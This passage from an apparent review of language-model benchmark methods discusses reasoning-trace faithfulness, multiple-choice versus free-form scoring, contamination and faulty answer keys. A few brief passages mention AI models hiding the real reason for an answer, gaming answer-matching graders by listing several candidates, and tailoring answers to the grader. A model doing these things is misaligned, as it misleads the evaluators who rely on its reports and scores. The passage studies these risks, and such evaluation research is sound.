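The written steps can still matter when a model prefers an option early, because a wrong step might make it switch. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly. They changed one step of the trace, for example so that it ruled out the correct option, then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. On MMLU, the model then gave a wrong answer in 22% of cases. The rate was 7.5% in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts, two of MMLU's subjects, and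 it averaged 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

In the remaining cases, the model either ignored the false step or noticed and corrected it. Only correcting the step shows that the model was using the trace. Human annotators could tell the two apart, agreeing on 97% of a sample. An automatic grader was much less dependable, classing from 4% to 89% of the recoveries as ignoring the step, depending on its instructions.

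### Three checks and their gaps

Balepur and colleagues ran three checks before relying on their choices-only traces.

They first compared each model's choices with and without reasoning. Most models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict, so reasoning had not greatly changed their behaviour. But a model that picks an option immediately and then justifies it would also keep its answer. The check therefore shows that the trace accompanies a choice typical of the model, but not whether the trace produced that choice.

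They then gave the traces to GPT-5, which predicted the chosen option with over 90% accuracy. This rules out traces that argue for one option and end in another. The test is not demanding, because several of the published traces end by naming the chosen option. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a trace can support and predict an answer that the model took directly from the prompt. GPT-5 also could not tell from the traces which choices were correct.

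For the last check, they altered the options of 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly. They duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced an option with nonsense such as "banana", or made the correct option false. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. With no failures in 42 questions, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. More importantly, a stray "banana" is more obvious than the cues that matter in real benchmarks, such as slightly more careful wording in the correct option. The hint studies show that how often models acknowledge a cue varies widely with the cue.

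Balepur and colleagues call their traces "soft evidence", which seems right. A trace can suggest that a model used a particular cue, and an evaluator can test this by removing the cue and running the question again, as Balepur and colleagues did when they replaced the car engine with a gas stove. Counts of how often models use each strategy are less reliable, because they depend on every trace being accurate.

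### Grading the reasoning as well as the letter

Nwadike and colleagues propose that evaluators grade the trace too. They regard a bare score as the weakest evidence of reasoning. Publishing the traces without checking them adds little, and stronger claims require checking the steps. They suggest two measures:

step validity rate = average share of valid steps per trace

verified solution rate = share of traces in which every step is valid

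If one trace has ten valid steps out of ten and another has nine out of ten, the step validity rate is 95% and the verified solution rate is 50%. Long traces are less likely to pass the second measure. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being valid, only 36% of 20-step traces will pass. A trace also fails if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, which reasoning models often do.

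Even valid steps may have played no part in the model's choice of answer. Nwadike and colleagues therefore recommend altering steps that should matter and measuring how often the answer changes as expected. This test penalises good error correction, because the answer stays the same both when a model corrects the altered step and when it doesn't use its trace. Altering three steps per question on MMLU-Pro would also take about 36,000 extra runs.

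A program can easily check validity in arithmetic, code and formal proofs. For history or medicine, the evaluator needs experts or another language model, and Nwadike and colleagues accept that a model's judgement is weaker evidence. The sensitivity of the graders used by Young and by Jia and Mu suggests that such results would depend heavily on the grader's instructions.

Grading reasoning traces could also make them less faithful if developers trained models to score well. Chua and Evans had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that a cue had swayed. Only one response in each pair acknowledged the cue's influence, and GPT-4o strongly preferred the other. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o was standing in for the reward models that developers use in training. Still, rewarding convincing reasoning could plausibly train models to leave out the real reason for their answers.

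A model that tests each option in turn can write a trace in which every step is valid and affects its answer. Even a perfect grader would give this reasoning full marks, although it does not show that the model could solve the problem without the options.

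## Do multiple-choice scores agree with free-form answers?

The most direct way to test whether a model can solve a problem without the answer options is to remove them and have it write the answer. People used to have to mark these answers, but language models can now do most of the marking, so researchers can compare the two formats on thousands of questions.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

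A model asked to pick the main material of the Earth's core from a list of four only has to rank iron above basalt, magma and quartz. Without the list, it has to rank iron above everything else it could write. In Chandak and colleagues' formal account, a model answers a free-form question correctly if its response belongs to the set of correct answers, while a multiple-choice question only requires it to separate one member of that set from a few non-members. A model that could check any proposed answer could therefore solve every multiple-choice question by checking each option. But a model that solves multiple-choice questions can't necessarily check answers, because it can pick the best of four options without being able to determine whether any of them is correct.

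Producing an answer is not always harder than choosing one. A model asked for an odd number can hardly fail, because so many answers are correct. Options can also mislead. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of audio comprehension, five commercial models all answered a summary question correctly in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

The two formats can agree on the level of a score, on the ranking of models, or on which questions a model gets right. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others. Suppose a model gets the first 60 of 100 questions right with answer options and the last 60 right without them. Its score is 60% both times, but the formats agree on only 20 questions. If every model loses 20 points without options, the ranking stays the same although every score changes.

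### Agreement on individual questions

In answer matching, the model writes a free-form answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer, usually the text of the correct option. Chandak and colleagues tested how well this method and several others identify correct free-form answers.

They needed a measure that allows for coincidence. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything will be right 70% of the time. Scott's pi compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

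π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

Here m is the average of the shares of answers that the two graders accept. Pi is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For the grader that accepts everything, m is 0.85 and P_e is 0.745, so pi is about −0.18.

Chandak and colleagues first used the hardest questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a rule-based program can check. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and the program's verdicts served as the truth:

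| Method | Agreement with the truth (Scott's pi) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grading without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Separate true-or-false verdict on each option | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze format | 0.07 |

The true-or-false method gives the point only if the model accepts the correct option and rejects all the others. It put accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, so the two methods look equivalent if only the total scores are compared. However, a pi of 0.43 at those accuracies means that the true-or-false method gave the wrong verdict on about 28% of the questions.

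In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice and free-form answers gave different results, the model was right with options and wrong without them. With a free-form accuracy of 52%, a pi of 0.26 implies that the two results differed on about 34 of every 100 questions and that the multiple-choice score was about 76%. If each question had four options, blind guessing would explain about 12 of those 34 differences.

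The comparison between 0.26 and 0.97 is slightly unfair. The matching model graded the same responses as the program, but multiple choice required Qwen2.5-7B to answer again under a different prompt. Some answers would have changed even with the same prompt, and each change lowers pi. A second free-form run would show how many. But chance is unlikely to be the main cause, because random changes from right to wrong would be about as common as changes from wrong to right.

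Other studies also found weak agreement on individual questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, had people grade free-form answers to 100 Chinese questions about maternity and infant care. The correlation between being right in the two formats was 0.39 for GPT-4, 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.33 for ChatGLM-6B, a small Chinese model. In *LongAudioSpan*, about 39% of the free-form answers were partly correct. Of all answers, 21% were correct in both formats, 15% were wrong in both, 19% were correct only with options and 6% were correct only without them. Excluding the partly correct answers, the formats agreed about 59% of the time, which gives a pi of about 0.17.

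### Checking answer matching against people

No program can check the answers to most questions in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so Chandak and colleagues graded the models' answers by hand. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B each answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions and all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Two researchers independently compared the responses with the reference answers, using web search and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. They kept the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both conditions.

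On these questions, the best models that graded by comparing responses with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, came close. Models that graded without the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were wrong answers it accepted as correct. Multiple-choice results agreed least with the human graders.

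The human graders relied on the reference answers too, since two people cannot be experts in every field the tests cover. The study is therefore good evidence that models can determine whether two answers mean the same thing, at least when a question has a single answer, but it doesn't show that the reference answers are correct.

Without the answer options, scores on the remaining GPQA Diamond questions dropped by over 20%, and the best of the 17 models compared, all from 2025 or earlier, reached about 60%. A test that looks nearly solved as multiple choice can therefore still leave plenty of room for improvement when answers are free-form.

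### Do the rankings change?

Chandak and colleagues found that removing the options also changed the models' ranking. Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, perhaps because their developers had trained them mainly for conversation. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but GPQA Diamond had only 126 questions, which gives a score of 60% a standard error of more than four points, so smaller changes on that benchmark mean little.

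Three studies from 2026 found more stable rankings. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five-option questions about patients' hospital discharge summaries. For a random sample of 200 patients, 23 models also answered in free form, and GPT-5.4 graded those answers against reference answers. On questions about the content of the summaries, the two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation (how closely they follow a straight line) of 0.948 and a Spearman correlation (which uses only the ranks) of 0.879. On questions about which part of the summary supported an answer, the figures were 0.934 and 0.890.

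Kim and colleagues conclude that multiple choice is a practical substitute for free-form testing on their benchmark. But the Spearman correlation between the two formats is 0.879 among 23 models, which means a model's rank typically differs by about three places (root mean square) between them. That difference would matter little to someone separating strong models from weak ones, but it would matter to someone choosing between the top three.

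Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, wrote 480 six-option questions about professional rules and procedures in 116 occupations, such as the safe concentration of anaesthetic gas in a veterinary clinic. Fifteen models answered with and without the options. Three models from different companies graded each free-form answer, and the majority decided. Krishnan and colleagues report that scores were about 7–9 points lower without options. The same three models led in both formats:

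| Model | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected for guessing | Free form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 50.4% | 50.6% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped first place, but differences of one or two points on 480 questions could easily be chance. The middle column, which applies the blind-guessing formula, nearly matches the free-form scores, so guessing is enough to explain the gap for these three models. The close match may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Krishnan and colleagues discarded any that three smaller models all answered correctly with the options in view, which would tend to remove questions whose options gave away the answer.

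Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about that day's BBC News stories in six languages. Over 850 paired answers, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2–71.1% without them, depending on which of three models did the grading. Correcting for guesses lowers the multiple-choice score only to 83.6%, so about 13 points of the gap remain. The ranking of the six chatbots was the same in both formats for every grader. The gap was largest for the weakest chatbot, GPT-4o mini, at 22 points, and smallest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 11. Removing the options therefore widened the distances between strong and weak models, which makes it easier for a ranking to survive. (Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions, so its gap is less certain.)

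### When the level and the ranking both change

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026), a study of video questions, shows how much the result can depend on how free-form answers are graded. The study tested Gemini 3.6 Flash answering directly and three agents that search a video step by step, using six benchmarks. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each free-form answer from 0 to 100 against the text of the correct option. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 80, which the grading instructions describe as "mostly correct".

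All four systems did better with options on every benchmark. The study did not set out to rank them, but the order changed on some benchmarks. These are the results on a public subset of 500 questions from EgoSchema, a set of five-option questions about videos filmed from the wearer's point of view:

| System | Multiple choice | Free form, Claude grader | Free form, GPT grader |
|---|---|---|---|
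| Gaia (agent) | 81.0% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| Deep Video Discovery (agent) | 73.8% | 25.4% | 25.6% |
| Active Video Perception (agent) | 71.8% | 9.2% | 15.4% |

Gaia fell from first to third with either grader. Which system came first without options depended on the grader.

Gaia may have understood many of the EgoSchema videos even though its score fell from 81.0% to 18.2%. The correct options are full sentences that summarise what someone did, and a system can describe the same event with different details. When Piercy and colleagues had another model match each of Gaia's free-form answers to the closest option, 72.8% matched the correct one. This method is generous, since an answer only has to be closer to the correct option than to the distractors. Still, the result suggests that much of the gap comes from how closely answers had to resemble the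 reference to be marked correct.

The choice of 80 as the passing mark had an even larger effect than the choice of grader. Averaged over all systems, benchmarks and both graders, the results for different passing marks were:

| Rating required | Free-form accuracy | Lead of multiple choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.8% | 13.0 |
| 60 | 59.6% | 15.2 |
| 70 | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| 80 | 45.7% | 29.1 |
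| 90 | 32.5% | 42.2 |

The graders' instructions allowed 60 to 80 points for an answer that was off by one in a count. Such an answer would pass if the pass mark were 60 but usually fail if it were 80. In multiple choice, the system could have counted again when its number was not among the options.

Piercy and colleagues also let the agents search the whole video without options, then showed them the options only for the final choice. Every agent scored within 3.4 points of its ordinary multiple-choice score on every benchmark. The agents had therefore usually found enough evidence to recognise the answer, and seeing the options during the search added little. For Gaia, showing the options at the end closed 79–100% of the gap between the formats, but that figure also depends on the passing mark and was 33–100% with a mark of 50.

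### Why the studies reach different conclusions

A wide range of models makes a high correlation easier to obtain. In Kim and colleagues' full benchmark, scores on the content questions ran from 43% to 98%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A correlation of 0.948 leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, so models with the same free-form score would still differ in their multiple-choice scores by a standard deviation of about

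14 × √(1 − 0.948²) ≈ 4.5 points

This is small compared with a range of 55 points, but large compared with the differences between leading models. If the real differences within a group of models had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same scatter would reduce the correlation to

3 / √(3² + 4.5²) ≈ 0.55

The scatter may be smaller among strong models, whose scores have less room to vary. Even so, the high correlation that Kim and colleagues found is compatible with the changes in rank that Chandak and colleagues found, because multiple choice can reliably separate good models from bad ones and still put models of similar ability in the wrong order.

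The gap between the two formats also depends on the type of question. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested models on medical imaging. On questions about operating one manufacturer's scanners, they scored 88–95% with options but only 14–30% without. On some general topics in the physics of imaging, the leading models still scored 92–96% without options. The models apparently knew the textbook material well enough to produce it, but could only recognise the more obscure details. A benchmark with many questions about such details will show a larger gap, and its ranking of models will depend more on the format.

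Models can also score much higher on multiple-choice calculations than on free-form ones because a model that computes the wrong value can still pick the correct option if it is the closest. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that accuracy fell by 12 to 39 points when models had to compute an answer instead of choosing one. Correcting for guesses and removing questions with faulty answer keys left a gap of 12 to 27 points. On some problems, the models calculated the same wrong value in both formats but picked the closest option when they were given choices.

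On other tests, the gap disappears or reverses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the formats on five models. The models scored 9.2 points higher with options on MMLU, but showed no significant difference on a short test of facts about AI. On BBQ, a test of social bias, every model scored 3.3 to 9.2 points higher without options. All five scored at least 97.5% in free form, so most of the differences that could rank them appeared only in the multiple-choice version.

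Changes to a model can also affect its ability to recognize a correct answer differently from its ability to produce one. Developers sometimes prune a model by removing some of its parameters, which makes it cheaper to run. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruning harmed free-form answers more than multiple-choice ones in all four combinations of model and dataset that it tested. A developer who checked a pruned model only with multiple-choice questions would underestimate the damage. Similarly trained models may rank in the same order in both formats, but multiple-choice scores are less reliable for comparing a pruned model with its original.

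### Where answer matching fails

Answer matching works only if the reference covers every correct answer. If a question asks for a network of points and lines that contains a loop, there are endless correct answers, and a matching model given only one of them as a reference may reject the others. A program could check for a loop instead. Chandak and colleagues accept that matching is unsuitable for questions like this, and for translation, summaries and most code.

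*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders with only the reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Graders working from the same incomplete list all make this mistake, so adding more graders and averaging their scores doesn't remove it. Suzgun and colleagues' three graders gave the same verdict on 95% of answers, which shows that the grading was consistent but doesn't rule out shared errors.

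Restricting the test to questions with one answer removed more than half of the questions that Chandak and colleagues considered, with particularly heavy losses in law, psychology and history. A free-form version of MMLU-Pro therefore tests a different mix of subjects, which could change the ranking by itself. When Chandak and colleagues compared the formats on all the questions, including those that need the options, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, but not on the filtered set.

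Graders also need a rule for how specific an answer must be. Chandak and colleagues told the matching model to accept an answer only if it covered everything in the reference. "Labrador" would match the reference "dog", but "dog" would not match the reference "Labrador", even if the question gave no hint that it wanted a breed. Their instructions also allowed a response to contain additional correct answers, which a model could try to exploit by listing several candidates. Chandak and colleagues did not test how well matching resists such tactics, which would matter more once developers began to train for free-form scores.

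### Should free-form answers replace multiple choice?

Balepur and colleagues argue that evaluators should rely much more on answers that models write themselves. They point out that few real requests resemble multiple choice and that a model that chooses good answers may not write good ones. They also cite education research showing that multiple-choice questions mostly test whether students can recall, understand and apply knowledge, and that questions testing analysis and evaluation are easier to write in a free-form format. Students find free-form questions harder, so using more of them could also keep benchmarks useful for longer.

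Short free-form answers would not suit every subject. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible answer to more than 20% of commonsense questions. For such questions, they suggest keeping the options but asking the model to justify its choice, so that a good argument for a different option can earn partial credit. This requires grading explanations reliably, which is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference.

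Multiple choice remains suitable for tasks in which a model has to compare given answers, such as ranking search results or judging other models' work. It can also help diagnose errors. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) used it to test whether GPT-4o lacked knowledge of who had written an academic paper or knew but could not recall the names, which a free-form test alone would not distinguish.

Multiple choice needs no grader whose judgement could be wrong, which is the main argument for keeping it as the standard. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can find inconsistencies in scientific papers, tried free-form answers on eight models. Scores and rankings changed depending on which model graded the same answers, and graders tended to favour models from their own family, so the benchmark kept multiple choice.

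This objection is strongest where the grader has to judge how good an answer is. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of such favouritism when the grader only had to match a short answer to a reference, and changing the matching model did not significantly alter the rankings. The video study falls between these cases because its graders had reference answers but rated longer descriptions on a scale. Grading the same answers again usually changed a score by less than a tenth of a point, while switching to the other grader changed it by up to 11.9 points. Reporting several runs with one grader would therefore make the scores look more precise than they are.

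Multiple choice also saves less money than it seems to. Marking letters costs little, but most of the cost of an evaluation comes from generating the responses. Chandak and colleagues found that their 17 models gave longer responses when shown options, because they often solved the problem first and then worked through the list if their answer wasn't there. Free-form responses were shorter, so even with the small added cost of answer matching, the total was about the same or lower. Preparing the questions takes more work. Grading a response and checking the question took about a minute for MMLU-Pro, and about five minutes for each GPQA Diamond question with its four responses.

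On this evidence, free-form scores better measure whether a model can produce short factual or numerical answers, provided that each question has a single correct answer and people have checked the grader on a sample. When answers are long or open to interpretation, a free-form score may depend more on the grader and the passing mark than on the model. Chandak and colleagues suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside free-form ones so that evaluators can notice when a model does unusually well only when another model grades it, and check whether it has learned to tailor its answers to the grader.

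## How far do memorised and faulty questions distort the score?

Memorised questions and wrong answer keys can still distort the score when a benchmark asks for free-form answers or reorders the options. A model that saw a question and its answer in training may be able to write the answer as easily as pick it from a list. If the key is wrong, a grader that uses it as the reference will reject correct answers.

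### Looking for contamination

A question is contaminated if it or its answer was in a model's training data. Developers rarely disclose that data in full, so other researchers rely on indirect evidence. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) lists the usual methods: comparing release dates, searching the web for the questions, and prompting a model to reveal text it has memorised. Ovcharov used the last method, asking models to fill in a hidden distractor. All of these methods can miss contamination, because developers keep updating their models and questions can leak indirectly.

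Balepur and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks for *BenchMarker*, searching Google for the text and correct answer of up to 1,000 questions from each. GPT-5 then judged whether the results contained the question itself, not just the relevant fact. On a test sample, 86% of the questions GPT-5 flagged were really online, but it flagged only about 56% of those that human annotators had found there.

The search flagged 45% of MMLU and 24% of MMLU-Pro. Ten models averaged 85% on the flagged MMLU questions and 75% on the others. Memorisation could explain this 10-point gap, but many exam questions are online because flashcard and tutoring sites use them, and such questions may be easier. On TruthfulQA, the models did slightly worse on the flagged questions.

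When Balepur and colleagues removed all the flagged questions from the 12 benchmarks, no model changed rank. For a better comparison, they also removed the same number of questions at random, and no model's two scores differed by more than 0.8 points. By this measure, contamination had a small effect, but the measure misses many questions that appear online and can't detect training on the benchmark's own files.

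A model may also have learned a fact from a contaminated question without storing the question. Nwadike and colleagues use "memorisation" only for near-exact retrieval of earlier text, which typically fails when the wording changes more than slightly. This suggests also testing models on questions changed so that the stored answer is no longer correct.

### Replacing the key

Sánchez Salido and colleagues did this with the none-of-the-others substitution. In the question about the Earth's core, "None of the other answers" would replace "iron", so a model that had only memorised "iron" as the answer would not find it in the list.

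They tested 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 from UNED-Access 2024, a Spanish university-entrance exam that nobody had published. Both tests had English and Spanish versions, and the models had to reply with a letter. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. These losses are relative. In percentage points, they come to about 36 and 32 on the English versions, which gave these results:

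| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, key replaced | Private exam, original | Private exam, key replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78% | 30% | 75% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops probably rely most on memorised answers. They report that accuracy fell further on the public test than on the private one, and further in the original language than in translation.

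The private exam is better evidence against this conclusion than for it, because the models still lost half their accuracy on questions they are very unlikely to have seen. Contamination might explain the extra seven points lost on MMLU, but the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. The translations don't support the conclusion either, because the average loss was slightly larger in the translated version of each test (58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU, and 50.2% against 49.8% for the exam).

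### Other reasons for the drop

The substitution makes the task harder. A model only has to rate iron as more plausible than the three other options to choose it, but it has to reject all three to choose "None of the other answers". If it correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will reject all three only 73% of the time.

This effect is clearest on questions that no model could have memorised. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) generated new arithmetic problems for Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list and doesn't write text. Each problem came with three candidate answers and a "None" option. Jev scored 99% when the correct number was listed and 7% when it wasn't. For 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, it chose 639 over 642, 644 and "None".

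When Zhong and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each of these wrong candidates, it rejected all three in 99% of cases. It also tended to give "None" a higher probability when the answer was missing, although usually not the highest in the list. Choosing "None" whenever its probability passed a lower threshold raised correct rejections from 7% to 79% and lowered accuracy by only two points when the answer was present. Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model with reasoning switched on, scored 100% on both versions, so the failure is not inevitable. But a score can fall from 99% to 7% without any memorised questions.

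Models are less likely to choose "none of the above" when it is correct if the other options are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), Jev and similar models correctly chose it for 93–100% of lists of random options, but for only 7–37% of lists of plausible options about European human-rights cases.

Models can also learn to avoid this option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that it is usually wrong in exams, and a model may pick that up in training. GPT-3.5 scored 9% on the altered MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the option. The option's wording also matters. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered mathematics problems whose correct option was always the last of five. It scored 16.7% when that option read "Something else" and 32.3% when it read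 "None of the above". Position is a less likely cause. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that video models gave "None of the above" almost no probability, and moving it around the list did not fix this in the one model tested. By contrast, Raman and colleagues found that reasoning models chose such an option too often.

The substitution makes the answer key wrong on some questions. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which definition best describes media convergence. If the best definition is removed, the second best becomes a reasonable answer. The paper's classifier put about 20% of MMLU questions in this category, though it may have included some that were fine. Sánchez Salido and colleagues filtered out only questions with options such as "none of the above" or "all of the above". If o3-mini chose the next-best answer on those 20%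 and kept its 89% accuracy on the rest, it would score 71%. That would account for 18 of the 24 points it lost. Under the same assumptions, the effect would account for only 17 of the 46 points Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a clinician check the altered questions. Of 100 questions from MedQA, the medical licensing test, only 68 passed. All the models used chain of thought but still lost accuracy on these 68. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Faulty substitutions therefore can't explain the whole drop. Bedi and colleagues attribute it to pattern matching, but a harder task and a tendency to avoid the substituted option would also produce it.

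### Making the option right only some of the time

A program that always chose "None of the other answers" would score 100% on the test by Sánchez Salido and colleagues. WiCkeD, by Elhady and colleagues, prevents this by replacing a random option with "None of the above", which is then correct in about a quarter of the altered questions on a four-option test. Elhady and colleagues did not alter questions that ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. They also showed the models five solved examples, usually including one where "None of the above" was right, which should reduce any aversion to choosing it.

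The average score of 18 open-weight models across six benchmarks fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. This drop is smaller than in the Spanish study, but the option is correct much less often in WiCkeD. If the whole loss came from a quarter of the questions, the models would have lost 49 points on those. The change also separated models that had scored similarly. Qwen2.5-7B trailed Llama-3.1-70B by two points on the original benchmarks and by 12 on WiCkeD. Chain of thought hardly changed the average loss on three versions of MMLU (5.2 points with it and 5.6 without), although two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they used it.

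Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, ran a similar test on newer models, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The questions came from QuALITY, a four-option reading test with long passages. Every question included "none of these", which was correct for two questions in five:

| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test | Missed "none" when it was right | Chose "none" when it was wrong |
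|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.6% | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 52.2% | 10.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 44.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 38.0% | 26.8% |

The two Gemini models rarely miss a correct "none", but they often choose it when the right answer is in the list. A test that replaced every correct answer with "none" would measure only how often models miss it. Such a test would also rank Qwen2.5-7B above Qwen3-32B, mainly because Qwen2.5-7B chooses "none" more readily. Replacing answers this way is a reasonable test of whether a model can detect that the right answer is missing, especially if "none" is sometimes wrong, but it is a poor measure of memorisation.

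### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) introduced MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU that annotators checked by hand, tracing questions to their original sources where they could. Young estimates that about 6.7% of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, with the errors concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. Because the errors cluster by subject, the estimate depends on which questions are sampled. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), experts found flaws in only 9 (2.4%) of the 373 MMLU questions that also appeared in MMLU-Redux.

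The same audit describes several kinds of fault. The answer marked correct may be factually wrong, or another option may be better. A question may ask about all cases when the marked answer covers only some of them, or it may depend on trivia that nobody could infer from the question.

Newer and harder benchmarks have faults too. According to LabIndex, a website about AI benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions may be invalid. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-marked six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes in all six. In many cases a correct answer had been marked against a wrong reference, so the published scores substantially understated what the models could do.

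Errors also spread, because researchers often build new benchmarks from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that later benchmarks contained mistakes carried over with questions from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

Checking thousands of questions by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers use the models' answers to decide which questions to check first. Strong models should agree with the answer key more often than weak ones, so if they agree less often on a question, its key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to nine benchmarks, and reviewers confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions.

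Land and Bikel compared 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each question, they tested whether more capable models were more or less likely to choose the key, the answer marked correct. Of the 200 keys that looked most suspicious by this test, 95% were wrong, but that figure relies on GPT-5.4's judgement, and strong models can share a misconception. If a question misleads them all, its key will look just as suspicious even when it is correct, so an expert still has to decide. Land and Bikel did not try to settle disputed keys in GPQA Diamond, because that takes specialist knowledge.

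Wrong answer keys can also help to detect contamination, since little would lead a model to give the same wrong answer as the key unless it had learned the key. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys in tests of such scoring, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to those tests, but the evidence can't show which.

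### Badly written questions

A question can have the correct answer marked and still be badly written. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues checked the 12 benchmarks against 19 rules that educators have used for over two decades. Under these rules, the stem should be clear, the distractors should be plausible, every option should fit the stem grammatically, and exactly one option should be correct. Writers should also avoid vague words such as "mostly" and the option "none of the above", and should put numerical options in order.

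In education, a question is unacceptable if it has two violations. More than 90% of the questions in seven of the 12 benchmarks probably fail that standard, including every question in HellaSwag. Questions from student exams had far fewer violations than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically.

The count probably makes the benchmarks look worse than they are. HellaSwag's stems are unfinished scenes, so they are likely to break any rule that a stem should ask a direct question. The judges were also language models, and the best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the labels, compared with 74% for always answering "no violation".

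The violations seem to affect scores. Ten models averaged 75% on questions with at least two violations and 83% on the rest, although badly written questions may also be harder for other reasons. Removing the questions with at least two violations moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random kept GPT-5 first and moved Sonnet only to third. The top three without the flawed questions were within a point of each other, so the reordering is better evidence that close rankings are fragile than that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of the ten.

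### The effect of 5% wrong keys

Suppose a share *e* of a benchmark's keys are wrong. If a model answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly, and gives the wrong answer that matches the key on a share *m* of the faulty ones, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

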